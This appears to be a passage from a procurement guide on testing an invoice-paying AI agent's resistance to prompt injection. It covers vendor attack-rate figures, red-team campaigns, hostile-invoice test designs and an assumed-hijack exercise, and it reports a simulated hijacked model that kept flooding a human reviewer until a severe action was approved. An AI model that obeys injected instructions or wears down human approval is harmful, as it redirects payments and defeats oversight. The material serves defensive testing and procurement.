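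Even for a product that has the safeguards, a zero success rate applies only to the attacks tested. Heaton (2026) reports in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* that an outside firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each against auto mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and none succeeded. Heaton also reports that a researcher's targeted attack then worked about 60–80% of the time. The account is a consultancy's commentary and the researcher's sample was small, but a small sample is enough to disprove a claim that attacks don't work.

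### Why these rates can't rank the vendors

Anthropic's table comes closest to a direct comparison, since each model faced the same set of attacks. But Anthropic ran the Claude models without extra safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have had some. It warns that Gemini 3.1 Pro's result isn't directly comparable, because that model was in the competition that supplied the attacks. Developers also receive competition data on their own models to train better defences, according to Dziemian, though Gray Swan holds some of the data back for later tests.

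OpenAI trains an automated attacker, GPT-Red, which reads a model's replies and improves its next attempt. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, far below the 3.1% and 20.0% Anthropic gives for the same model. The two companies could both be right, because their tests differ. OpenAI's figure is for direct injection, while Anthropic's figures are for hostile text in content the agent reads. OpenAI has also used GPT-Red's attacks in training since GPT-5.3, so the model had already been trained against this attacker.

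Test results also depend heavily on the attacker. In a copy of the Arena, GPT-Red succeeded against the older GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios that were not in its training. Human attackers had succeeded in only a small share of the same scenarios.

*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's "robustness" score of 97.13% for the newer GPT-6 Sol. That implies a failure rate of 2.87%, which can't safely be compared with the 0.2% for Opus 5 because the two tests may have used different attacks, goals or numbers of tries. Google used another method to test Gemini 4 Argon, with groups of AI agents as the attackers.

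A testing company that sells security can be biased towards high attack success rates because it benefits from them, just as a model developer benefits from low ones. PromptArmor, a security company, advertises its *FrontierBreach* as having leading attack success rates against models from every provider. The test's scenarios are long business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, so they may be closer to a buyer's own use than a short exercise would be.

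A vendor's figures are more useful for tracking its own models on an unchanged test. Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 in all three of Anthropic's settings and in the Gray Swan benchmark, so the improvement is unlikely to be an accident of one attack set. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), from security expert Bruce Schneier's blog Schneier on Security, describes prompt injection in general as impossible to prevent but says developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases.

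### From one attempt to two hundred

A rate per attempt sounds reassuring because it is small, but an attacker can usually try again. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the result of one doesn't affect the next. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

P(success within k tries) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

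For p = 0.5%, this gives about 5% after 10 tries, 22% after 50 and 63% after 200. An attacker who sent the invoice agent one hostile invoice every working day would reach 200 tries in about ten months.

The formula uses the number of hostile messages, not all messages. Dziemian warns that a 0.5% rate matters because agents may process thousands of outside items a day. That is true if many of those items are attacks, but honest items, such as real invoices, give an attacker no chance to succeed.

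The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, and published results rarely fit that assumption. The next table applies the formula to tests that reported both a single-attempt rate and a result for repeated attempts.

| Test | Success per try | Tries | Formula gives | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, CAISI | 57% | 25 | nearly 100% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
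| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, newer Arena attacks | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 5, operating a computer | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7% |

In every row, the measured result is lower than the formula's, probably mainly because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose a test has ten scenarios. In nine, no attack ever works, and in the tenth, 5% of attempts work. The average success rate is 0.5%, which the formula turns into 63% of scenarios broken after 200 tries at each. The actual share would almost certainly be 10%, because only the tenth scenario can be broken.

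That is good news only for a company whose task resembles one of the nine. If paying an invoice resembles the tenth, the chance of a successful attack within 200 tries is nearly 100%, and both the 0.5% and the 63% are much too low. The buyer can't tell from the average which case applies.

Real attackers also learn from their failures, so their later attempts can be more likely to succeed. CAISI's team raised the success rate from 11% to 81% by designing attacks for the model, and "The Attacker Moves Second" (Nasr et al.) reports similar jumps. The formula doesn't account for this learning because it keeps p fixed.

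Detection has the opposite effect. After three suspicious invoices, an administrator may block the sender before the attacker makes the other 197 attempts. This protection depends on someone noticing the attack. The Arena showed that a hijacked agent's reply may give no sign of trouble, so the logs of refused calls are a better place to look.

Attempts on different customers can be related too. If one company's agent follows malicious instructions in an invoice, an attacker can send the same wording to every company on that platform. A low average success rate across many attacks may therefore hide one attack that works on almost all of them.

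Repeated attempts can greatly increase an attack's success rate, even when the formula doesn't fit. VentureBeat reports that a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer with extended reasoning and no extra safeguards, succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding setting, none of 200 attempts on the same model worked.

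### Interpreting a vendor's rate

If a salesperson tells the company that the invoice platform "blocks 99.5% of prompt injections", the company should first find out whether the vendor tested the model alone, the model with a filter, or the whole platform with the customer's settings. The vendor should name the model version and say whether extended reasoning and each safeguard were on.

Changing one setting can greatly affect how well a model resists attacks. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) describes a study of 15 models. Attacks spread over a conversation succeeded against Grok 4.1 Fast 88% of the time, and switching on reasoning roughly halved that rate. The models ranked differently when the attacks were single messages. The study tested attacks typed directly to the model, so its percentages don't apply to attacks contained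 in invoices.

The company should then ask where the attacks came from, when the testers wrote them, and whether anyone revised them after seeing how this product responded. If the vendor used a public benchmark, the model's developers may have trained it on similar attacks. The company should also ask what the attacker knew and whether the agent read the hostile text in every run.

The vendor should say what the 99.5% is a percentage of. It could be the share of all attempts that failed, the share of different attacks that failed, or the share of scenarios in which every attempt failed. The vendor should also give the number of attempts per scenario and explain what the judge counted as a successful attack. If an attack had to deceive the user as well as trigger a payment, the company needs the rate for triggering a payment alone. It also needs the share of ordinary invoices that the agent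 processed correctly under the same settings.

The answers should have a date, because published results can change. OpenAI (2026) revised its card for GPT-6 Astra on 22 September to correct health-related scores from a misconfigured test, and noted that it had updated some of its alignment tests. A buyer should keep a copy of the version it relied on.

The most useful document is a list with one row for each scenario, showing the attacker's goal, the number of attempts and the number of successes. The company can use it to calculate the success rate per attempt and the share of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded. It can also look for a row that resembles a supplier changing its bank details. If that row shows 10 successes in 200 attempts, the attack worked 5% of the time, and a 99.5% average block rate over the whole test should not reassure the company. If no row resembles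 it, the vendor hasn't tested the attack the company is most worried about.

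## How a buyer can test the boundary before signing

If the vendor's results don't include an attack like changing a supplier's bank details, the company can test it in an acceptance test, which the product has to pass before the company signs. The test should use the configuration the company intends to run, because its choice of sources, tools and limits largely determines what a hijacked agent could do.

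### Building a safe copy

The vendor or integrator sets up an isolated copy of the agent with the same model version, system prompt, tools, rules and filter thresholds as the planned system. Its connectors lead to a test mailbox, a purchasing database of invented suppliers, and a payment system that can't move money. Every outgoing request goes to a server the company runs, which records it and passes nothing on.

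The hostile invoices contain marker instructions, which are harmless but traceable. Each invoice could ask for payment to a different invented account number, so that a number in the payment queue identifies the invoice it came from. An instruction to end the reply with a code word would also be harmless, but it wouldn't show whether the agent can be made to pay the wrong account. The tester should check the payment queue because, as *Cortex* (2026) points out, a marker in the agent's transcript can't confirm that the agent did its legitimate job.

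The test documents should look ordinary, because the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation. A company name such as "Test Attack Ltd" on an invoice, for example, makes the evaluation obvious.

The company also needs the vendor's written permission, since attacking a hosted service without it may break the vendor's terms or the law. The permission should name the accounts, dates and methods, and a person on each side who can stop the test. It should also cover any other company whose systems the test will touch, such as the model's host.

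Before counting results, the tester has to show that the attack could have worked. When no attack worked on one group of office tasks, even without a defence, Narisetty and colleagues checked whether their test was broken. They found that the hostile text had reached the model, which ignored it, and that the agent could achieve three of the six attack goals when asked directly. Failed attacks on the other three goals were therefore little evidence of resistance to injection. For the invoice agent, the tester can switch off the payment rule and ask the agent to pay an invented account. If the agent can't make that payment, a later count of zero successful attacks is not evidence that the rule works.

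### Pass-or-fail checks for ordinary software

A buyer can test a deterministic control with a script that takes the model's place, as in the earlier test of the agent's scope. The script requests forbidden actions, each paired with a similar one that the platform should allow. The control fails the test if it handles even one request incorrectly.

| Control | Software must refuse | Software must allow |
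|---|---|---|
| Source list | A contract in a disabled file store | The same contract in the permitted folder |
| Tool list | A call to a file-sending tool | An order lookup |
| Payee | Payment to an unregistered account | Payment to the supplier's registered account |
| Amount | £10,001 for an order of £10,001 | £10,000 for an order of £10,000 |
| Repeat payment | A second payment for a fully paid order | The first payment |
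| Revoked permission | The next payment call after an administrator withdraws the right | The same call before the withdrawal |
| Approval | A call altered after the clerk approved it | The call exactly as approved |

The log should name the rule that caused each refusal. Otherwise the company can't tell whether the £10,001 payment failed because it was over the limit or because the test supplier's record was incomplete.

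Each check also needs several versions, because an attacker can write the same request in different ways. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) compared four sets of rules on 33 working variants of forbidden calls, such as adding a second recipient to an email or giving a number as text. A list of permitted tools let 27 variants through, simple checks on the arguments 18, more careful checks 6, and rules tied to the particular task 1. The simple and careful checks performed equally well against simulated attackers who didn't vary their arguments, so a test that tries each forbidden action in only one form won't show the difference between them.

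For the invoice agent, the variants could include an account number with spaces, an amount in another currency, a negative amount and an email address that merely begins with a supplier's domain. The tester should also send two payments for one order at the same moment, since both might pass the check before the system records either. If two identical calls get different answers, the tester needs to find out why. Permissions might be slow to update, or a model might be making a decision that the vendor described as deterministic.

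### Repeated trials for the model and its filters

Testing marking, training and filters takes many trials. Outside text could still reach the invoice agent by six routes: email text, attachments, staff uploads, signed contracts, tool descriptions or error messages, and the mail-sorting agent's summaries. The tester should try several kinds of attack on each route.

*The Framing Gap* (2026) shows why a buyer should test with a variety of injections. It tested GPT-4o mini, a small and now dated model, with ten kinds of injection and 20 trials of each. Nine kinds never worked, and the tenth worked every time. A buyer who left out the tenth would have concluded that the model was safe.

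That study also paired each hostile page with a clean one, and counted a success only if the agent leaked data from the hostile page and behaved safely with the clean page. Testers need this comparison because agents make mistakes even without an attacker. In tests by Aljumaily and colleagues, a small model with no defences took unauthorised actions in 40% of harmless runs. To correct for such mistakes, *Confidently Wrong* (2026) subtracts the rate at which a model shows the same behaviour on documents without an injection.

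After these fixed trials, skilled testers should attack the agent and revise their attempts as they learn. They should know its tools and rules, as a former employee of the integrator might. They can also learn from partial successes. If a hostile invoice makes the invoice agent look up an unrelated supplier but not pay it, the tester should keep working on that invoice. Zhu and Yang (2026), in *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems*, built an automated attacker that measures how far an agent gets along the attacker's intended path. On simulated workplace-chat tasks, it succeeded 77.1% of the time, compared with 58.3% for the best other automated attacker.

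### Ordinary invoices

Legitimate work should run throughout the test, with all defences on. The company can invent several hundred invoices that follow the pattern of last year's mail, including credit notes, poor scans and supplier messages such as "please ignore our previous invoice". An invoice counts as a success only if the right amount for the right supplier reaches the queue. The tester separately counts false alarms and invoices that the agent passed to a person. With 300 invoices and a success rate of 95%, the margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points.

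Running the same invoices with one defence off shows how much that defence reduces task completion. Aljumaily and colleagues found that the reduction depended on the model. Their smaller model completed 71% of harmless tasks with task-bound rules alone, but 44% with marking and a detector added. Their larger model completed nearly all its tasks either way. Each group had only 78 runs and both models were small, so the percentages won't carry over to a commercial platform.

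### What 300 failed attacks can show

Suppose the tester runs 300 fixed attacks and none succeeds. The true success rate could still be above zero. If it is p, the chance that n independent attacks all fail is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if n independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. With 300 trials, the bound is about 1%. If the true rate were higher, a clean result would occur less than one time in 20. The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p.

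Medical researchers use the rule when a drug trial finds no cases of a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to ask how thoroughly the trial looked for it, as well as how many patients were studied. For an agent, the equivalent question is whether the tester would have noticed a bad payment.

The rule can also be applied to subgroups of patients, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, and a buyer can apply it to input routes in the same way. If the 300 attacks are spread evenly over the invoice agent's six routes, each route gets 50 and its upper bound is about 6%. This per-route bound is more useful because an attacker can choose the weakest route. Lowering the bound to 1% for each route takes 300 trials per route, or 1,800 in all.

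One success in 300 raises the overall bound to about 1.6%. Vendors may also use slightly different formulas. *NetInjectBench* (2026) reports no unsafe actions in 240 attack scenarios and gives an upper bound of 1.58%, whereas the rule of three gives 1.25%.

The trials must be independent, which near-copies of one attack are not. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, recommends a standard correction that divides the number of trials by

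1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of trials in each family of similar attacks, and ρ measures how alike their results are, from 0 to 1. If the 300 attacks are 30 wordings with ten small variations each, and ρ is 0.1, they are worth about 158 independent trials. The upper bound rises to roughly 1.9%. If ρ is 0.5, it is about 5.5%. Kaur treats the correction as an approximation, but it's good enough to show that copying an attack 300 times doesn't achieve much.

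### Why the 1% doesn't apply to an adaptive attacker

The bound applies only to the attack wording tested, so it doesn't cover an attacker who finds new wording. *Learning to Inject* (2026) reports that two standard attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet each failed in all 144 trials, with an upper bound of 2.6% on each success rate. Another standard attack, worded differently, succeeded about 3.4% of the time in the same test.

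If an adaptive tester makes 300 attempts and learns from each one, the attempts aren't independent. Kaur argues that the whole campaign is one trial, and *Cortex* applies the same rule. After one failed campaign, the exact formula gives an upper bound of 95% on the chance that a campaign succeeds, so the buyer learns almost nothing. After five failed campaigns by different people, each starting afresh, the bound is still about 45%. These bounds apply only to attackers with similar skill, knowledge and time to the testers.

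An adaptive campaign is still worth paying for because it may find an attack that works repeatedly. Such an attack proves that the agent has a weakness, and the company can then fix it or remove the permission it depends on. If the campaign finds nothing, the company should report the testers' skill, access and hours rather than a percentage.

A failed campaign is more informative if the testers have shown they can break something comparable. Kaur recommends measuring a test procedure on a system known to have the fault, which is called a positive control. The company could give its testers the same agent with the filters off, without telling them. If they can't hijack that version either, their failure against the full one is little evidence that the filters work.

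### Testing with the model assumed hijacked

No number of trials can show that the model will always resist, so the company should also find out what happens when it doesn't. In the assumed-hijack exercise, a tester takes the model's place in the isolated copy for a day, with the agent's tools and credentials. The tester may make any call in any order and tries to do as much damage as possible. David C advises assuming that the attacker controls the tools, and this exercise lets the company see what damage could result.

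The main result is the worst outcome the tester reached. For the invoice agent, the expected worst case is £100,000 of early payments a day to registered suppliers. The tester checks whether anything worse is possible, for example by trying to edit the supplier register with the agent's database credential.

The tester should also look for harm the agent can do using only authorised actions. Narisetty and colleagues didn't test attacks of this kind and name them as a remaining threat. For example, the invoice agent could put one supplier's prices in a draft reply to a competitor. Each step is permitted, and the only safeguard is a clerk noticing the prices before sending the draft.

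Aljumaily and colleagues simulated a version of this exercise with a model that always obeyed the attacker. They rated the worst action in each run from 0 to 10, with leaks of confidential data rated highest. The average was 7.1 when the only control was a list of permitted tools. Task-bound rules reduced it to 0.7, although the attacker still achieved something in 23% of runs. The remaining harm was mostly false or misleading text in reports and emails that the agent was allowed to write. The scores depend on the researchers' own severity scale, and a company that relies on those reports might rate false text much higher.

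In a simulation, a hijacked model kept sending requests to a human reviewer. With no software check in front of the reviewer, the model eventually got a severe action approved in every run. A limit of one request per job reduced this to 17% of runs. The reviewer's error rate was an assumption, so a company should run its own test, in which the tester fills the approval queue while a clerk works through it. The clerk should know that the test may include bad payments, but not which ones they are.

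### Recording and classifying the results

For every run, the log should record the settings and model version, the hostile document and how it reached the model, the full context, each tool call the model issued, and the rule that allowed or blocked it. The tester also needs the records from the test payment system and from the server that collects outgoing requests.

Each attack then falls into one of these classes.

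| Class | What happened | How to count it |
|---|---|---|
| Kept out | The hostile text never reached the model | A pass if a control blocked it; otherwise repeat the run |
| Ignored | The model read it and requested nothing harmful | The model resisted |
| Contained | The model requested a harmful action and software refused it | The model failed; the software passed |
| Harmful | The action took place | The platform failed |
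| Unclear | The run crashed or its output made no sense | Investigate; don't count it as resistance |

In Aljumaily and colleagues' tests with task-bound rules on, the larger model requested the attacker's action in 84% of attack runs, and the action took place in about 8%. A vendor that reports only how often the action took place hides how heavily its product depends on those rules. Unclear runs also matter because they made up 13% of the smaller model's attack runs and may have included some successful attacks.

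The tester should also note whether the agent finished its legitimate task. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026) reports a separate attack success rate for runs in which the agent did so. Successful attacks in those runs are probably the hardest to notice, because the clerk still gets the expected result.

When people have to judge misleading text, two of them should label the same sample without seeing each other's answers. Aljumaily and colleagues checked their automatic judge by hand and found that it counted agents as hijacked when they had only read a secret file. They changed the rule before calculating their results.

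The company should set its pass marks before seeing any results. If there is any harmful payment or any failure in the pass-or-fail checks, the company should delay signing until the vendor fixes the problem and the tester repeats the check. A contained attack need not delay signing if the company is willing to rely on the control that stopped it.

### When to test again

A test result applies to the configuration that produced it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend evaluating agents under changes in tools, models and access to resources. The pass-or-fail checks are automated and quick, so the company can run all of them after any change. Which of the slower tests to run depends on what changed.

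| Change | Further tests |
|---|---|
| Model version, system prompt, parser or filter | Fixed attacks on every route, ordinary invoices and a new adaptive campaign |
| Connector or source | Fixed and adaptive attacks on that route, and the hijack exercise if the agent gains access |
| Tool, tool description or credential | Fixed attacks that use the tool, and the hijack exercise |
| Policy or spending limit | New variants of the forbidden calls, ordinary invoices and the hijack exercise if the change allows more |

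A newer or more capable model isn't necessarily safer. In Aljumaily and colleagues' tests, the larger model requested the attacker's action in 86% of undefended runs, and the smaller one in 67%. A warning in the prompt reduced the larger model's rate to 55% but barely changed the smaller model's. Zhu and Yang suggest that a weak agent may look safe because it can't complete the attacker's task, and that this protection disappears when the vendor upgrades the model. The company should keep every attack that worked and retry it after each change, along with new ones.

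### Who should run the tests

| Tester | Cost to the buyer | Access | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Low | Full access to the product; little knowledge of the buyer's work | Wants the sale |
| Buyer | Staff time, and perhaps training | Knows its own suppliers, rules and records; sees only what the vendor allows of the product | The project team may want to go ahead |
| Independent firm | Usually the highest | Whatever the vendor and buyer grant | May want repeat business or sell a remedy |

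An outside firm may not be independent. Milliman's *Securing AI agents* (2026) describes a test of a fictional travel assistant that Milliman had built. The security company DeepKeep attacked it with automated tools and by hand, and got it to insert fake records and change the structure of its database. Milliman then tested DeepKeep's firewall on the assistant's user input. The firewall blocked 94% of attacks and wrongly blocked 4% of legitimate requests, which met the agreed targets. The weaknesses were real, but DeepKeep sells the product that the paper presents as a remedy, and Milliman doesn't say how many attacks the firewall was tested against.

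DeepKeep's testers worked only through the assistant's public interface and had no access to its code. A stranger on the internet would have the same access, but testing the invoice agent this way would miss most of its boundary. Outsiders attack that agent by email, and a tester who can't see refused calls can't tell whether the model resisted an attack or software stopped it.

The company's own staff can run the pass-or-fail checks and the ordinary invoices, with a vendor engineer to help set them up. The adaptive campaign and the hijack exercise need more skill, so they should be run by an outside firm that doesn't sell a defence for the same product and is paid a fixed fee whatever the result. If the budget covers only one of those two, the hijack exercise is the better choice for a payment agent, because it takes about a day, doesn't depend on the tester finding the right wording, and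 shows how much the company could lose.

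## The evidence request, certificates and contract terms

When the company sets the pass marks for its tests, it should also decide how each possible vendor answer will affect the purchase, because it is harder to be strict once a project team has a working demonstration. The table below combines the requests about sources, text defences, system design, scope and testing into one form to send to the vendor. It includes an inadequate answer for each question, since a vendor can give a true answer to a slightly different question.

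### The request table

| No. | Question | Evidence that answers it | Inadequate answer | Consequence of an inadequate answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | By which routes can text or images enter the context? | A list, checked against the full context of one test job | "Only sources you connect" | Assume outsiders can write to any unlisted route |
| 2 | Does software refuse a source once an administrator removes it? | A log of refused reads by link, search and connected agent | The agent's reply that it can't open the file | Keep confidential stores disconnected |
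| 3 | Do provenance labels survive saving, indexing and memory? | A demonstration that follows one sentence through all three | Markers in the prompt | Switch off memory and the search index |
| 4 | Which inputs does the injection filter not scan? | A diagram of the agent's loop with the gaps marked | "We scan everything" | Ignore the filter when deciding |
| 5 | How many attacks does the filter miss, and how many false alarms does it raise? | Both rates at one threshold, and a run on the buyer's own mail | A single accuracy figure | Run the filter in log-only mode first |
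| 6 | What happens when the filter or policy service fails? | A demonstration with the service stopped | An uptime figure | Require a fix if the agent can move money or send data |
| 7 | Which parts of an important tool call can outside text alter? | A data-flow diagram of one complete task | The name of a design, such as CaMeL | Remove the call or have a person make it |
| 8 | Which rule protects those parts? | The rule as the software runs it, and who can change it | A summary in plain English | Treat the call as unprotected |
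| 9 | How can untrusted data become trusted, or a blocked call go ahead? | A list of exceptions, with a log entry for each use | "Administrators can override" | Switch the exceptions off |
| 10 | What can each tool's credential do in the connected system? | The rights recorded in that system | A list of tool names | Reduce the rights before testing |
| 11 | Where can data leave, including through images and links? | A list of addresses with owners, and a test server that receives nothing | "We restrict outbound traffic" | Remove confidential data from the agent's reach |
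| 12 | Does an approval cover only the exact call? | A refusal after the tester alters an approved call | A screenshot of the approval button | Don't count approval as a control |
| 13 | Does the log include refused calls, and can the agent alter it? | Entries for scripted forbidden calls, and a failed attempt to delete one | A sample of successful calls | Allow no action without a person |
| 14 | What did the vendor's injection tests try? | One row per scenario, with attempts, successes and settings | "Blocks 99.5%" | Assume the model will follow an injection |
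| 15 | What is the worst a tester achieved in the model's place? | A report on the buyer's own configuration | A letter confirming a penetration test | Postpone the decision |
| 16 | What can the vendor change without consent, and can the buyer go back? | The update policy and a demonstration of a rollback | "You always get the latest model" | Sign only a short contract |

Question 16 draws on a procurement checklist in which Traficom asks whether a customer can keep one model for at least one of its own release cycles, has time to test the replacement and can return to the earlier version. Traficom doesn't expect every product to meet every criterion, and tells buyers to choose the criteria that suit the task. For an agent that sorts newsletters, questions 1, 10 and 11 may be enough.

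The company should treat a blank as an inadequate answer. It should also record who at the vendor supplied each answer, the date, and the version it applies to.

Here are three rows as the company might complete them for the invoice agent. The results are invented.

| Question | What the vendor supplied | What the company found | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8. Payee rule | The rule, which requires the account to match the supplier register | Software refused all 12 payments to unregistered accounts | Accept the rule |
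| 10. Credentials | A tool list with a read-only lookup of the register | The database account behind the lookup could also edit the register, so the tester changed a supplier's bank details and the payment passed the rule | Require a separate read-only account, then repeat the hijack exercise |
| 11. Ways out | A list of four permitted addresses | The chat window loaded an image from the company's test server | Remove contracts from the agent's reach until the vendor fixes this |

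The payee rule works as the vendor described, but the database account makes it useless. A total score across the 16 questions would hide this, because the vendor could answer 15 well and still let an attacker redirect every payment.

### Deciding by the worst outcome still reachable

The decision should therefore depend on the worst outcome an attacker could still cause if the model did whatever the attacker wanted. The company takes that outcome from the hijack exercise and adds anything that an unanswered question leaves open. It then makes one of four decisions:

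- **Approve** if the person responsible for the loss accepts that outcome in writing, and the limits that prevent anything worse have passed their tests.
- **Approve with a narrower scope** if the outcome is unacceptable but depends on a tool, source or amount that the agent can do without.
- **Require a fix** if the outcome comes from a fault in a control the task needs. The company signs, or switches that function on, only after the vendor has corrected the fault and the tester has repeated the check.
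- **Reject** if the vendor can't or won't fix the fault, or if the agent would no longer be worth buying within the scope that remains.

Given the results above, the company would require a fix for the database account and remove the contracts from the scope. If both changes work, the worst outcome returns to the expected £100,000 a day of early payments to registered suppliers, which the finance director could reasonably accept.

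It may seem odd to give likelihood so little weight. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose the agent saves B pounds a year, and a successful attack would cost L pounds. If the company faces one serious attacker a year, who succeeds with probability p, the agent is worth having only if

p × L < B, or p < B / L

Suppose the saving is £60,000. If the most an attacker could take, L, is £100,000, the agent pays for itself as long as p is below 60%. If L is £3 million, p has to be below 2%. Under the rule for zero failures, a buyer would need about 150 adaptive campaigns, each by a fresh team and all unsuccessful, to support a figure that low. No buyer will pay for that many, and reducing L with a deterministic limit is much cheaper than proving that p is small.

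A company can apply a strict worst-case rule and still employ people, because it already limits the damage a dishonest clerk can do, with spending limits and a second person to release large payments. A clerk is also one person with a reputation to lose, whereas every copy of an agent may follow the same hostile instruction. The comparison still helps to set the limit, since a company that wouldn't let a new temporary clerk pay an unregistered account shouldn't let an agent do so.

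### What the Five Eyes guidance asks for

The joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners in the other four countries of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance is the closest thing to an official position on whether to buy such an agent. CISA (2026), the US civilian cyber agency, announced the guidance's release on 1 May.

The best-practice section has separate advice for designing, developing, deploying and operating agents, and the last three sets are partly for vendors. The agencies want vendors to filter for injections, attack their own agents in red-team exercises, keep full logs by default and be able to restore an earlier version. They also ask for defaults that stop the agent and refer uncertain cases to a person.

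Organisations that adopt agents should model the threats before deployment, prepare and test a response to a hijacked agent, and arrange regular outside reviews of highly privileged systems. They should start with little access and widen it only as evaluation supports it. Their policies should also state who is legally accountable and who owns the risk. For the invoice agent, whoever signs the decision owns the risk.

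Some of this advice works less well than the rest against injection. The agencies suggest that a second agent check new tasks against policy, and that agents check each other's output. If both agents read the same invoice containing an injection, it may work on both.

The advice to keep agents to low-risk and non-sensitive tasks is much stricter. The agencies also want organisations to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until security practices, evaluations and standards mature. They say that current evaluation results can change with small differences in wording and only partly reflect real conditions, which makes it nearly impossible to validate an agent's security reliably. CISA's short announcement leaves out the sentence about low-risk tasks, so a buyer should read the guidance itself.

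The same document recommends human approval for high-impact actions, evidently in the expectation that some organisations will go further than it advises. To stay closer to the advice, the company could have the agent match invoices to orders and leave a clerk to enter the payments. Or it could ask suppliers for structured electronic invoices, which ordinary software can process without a language model. The agencies recommend considering alternatives to agents for repetitive work. If the company still wants the agent to prepare payments, it should write down why neither option was good enough.

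### What certificates show about injection

A vendor may answer several of the 16 questions with a certificate. Common certificates differ in whether anyone did a check and what it covered.

| Assurance | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 report | An independent accountant examined the controls the vendor described, either on one date (Type 1) or over a period (Type 2) | Injection, unless the vendor included a control for it; the customer's own settings |
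| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | An outside body found that the organisation has a working system for managing its AI | Whether a particular agent resists or contains an attack |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | The vendor claims to meet baseline security requirements for AI, from design to retirement | Any attack success rate; an outside check, unless the vendor names the assessor |
| AIUC-1 certificate | An agent passed an audit written for AI agents, which includes adversarial testing | The buyer's sources, tools and limits; attacks outside the test |
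| Cloud Security Alliance AI questionnaire | The vendor answered a standard set of questions about its controls | Independent evidence, if the vendor only assessed itself |
| OWASP lists | The vendor knows the main risks, including prompt injection | Whether it did anything about them; OWASP doesn't certify products against the lists |

The buyer should read past the cover page of a SOC 2 report to the vendor's description of the system, any exceptions the auditor found, and the controls the vendor expects customers to operate. If the description doesn't include the agent platform, the report covers some other part of the business. If the customer has to restrict the payment tool, the buyer may find this stated plainly in the report but not in the sales material.

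ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages AI, including how it assesses risks and who is responsible for them. Traficom lists it as one of several frameworks that a buyer might require. The certificate is a reasonable sign of orderly management, but a company could hold it and still sell an agent that follows malicious instructions in an invoice.

ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, covers security more directly. The Five Eyes guidance links to version 2.1.1 of ETSI's requirements. A vendor that claims to meet them should name the version and show how it meets each requirement. The claim is most useful when it covers something the buyer can test, such as the permissions an AI system holds in other systems.

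AIUC-1 is the closest of the six to an injection test. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which wrote it, also arranges insurance for agents. An insurer that pays for failures has good reason to want demanding tests, though it also earns money when vendors seek certificates and policies. The buyer should ask for the test report behind the certificate and check which tools the agent had during the test. If a support agent could only answer questions, it may have earned its certificate fairly, but the certificate isn't evidence that an agent can handle payments safely.

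OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, has one list of security risks for language-model applications and another for agents. Prompt injection comes first in the 2025 list for language-model applications. The Five Eyes agencies warn that this list focuses on the models' weaknesses, so it may miss attacks specific to agents. The 2026 list for agents is the better starting point for threat modelling, but a vendor's claim to be "OWASP compliant" is meaningless for either list.

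The buyer should check the legal entity, product, edition and dates on each of these documents. A certificate can help with question 16, because auditors examine how a vendor controls changes. It can't answer questions 7, 8 or 15, which depend on how this company connects the agent to its own payments.

### Binding rules and advice

Vendors and consultants may also cite public rules, some of which bind nobody in the conversation. This is the position in October 2026.

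| Text | Whom it binds | Status |
|---|---|---|
| GSA clause 552.239-7001 | Vendors whose US government contracts contain it | In effect since 19 October; formal rulemaking to follow |
| Memorandum M-25-22 | US federal agencies, when they buy AI | Issued in April 2025; lawyers still cite it as federal policy |
| Article 15, EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Applies from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
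| NIST control overlays for agents | Nobody, unless a law, agency or contract adopts them | Proposed in August 2025; check for a final version before citing one |
| Five Eyes and Traficom guidance | Nobody | Published in 2026 as advice |

The General Services Administration (GSA) buys goods and services for the US government. Its clause covers systems that have a language model as a material feature and that receive or produce government data. According to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, it applies to new GSA solicitations from 19 October, and officials may add it to earlier ones or to existing contracts. GSA issued the clause as a deviation from its regulations, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, although the title of Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) calls it a final rule.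 The clause remains policy until GSA withdraws it or writes it into the regulations.

Although the clause doesn't apply to a private company's invoice agent, it is the most useful public model for a contract because it shows what a very large customer obtained after two rounds of industry objections. It mainly protects data, and the published accounts of it describe no test for injection.

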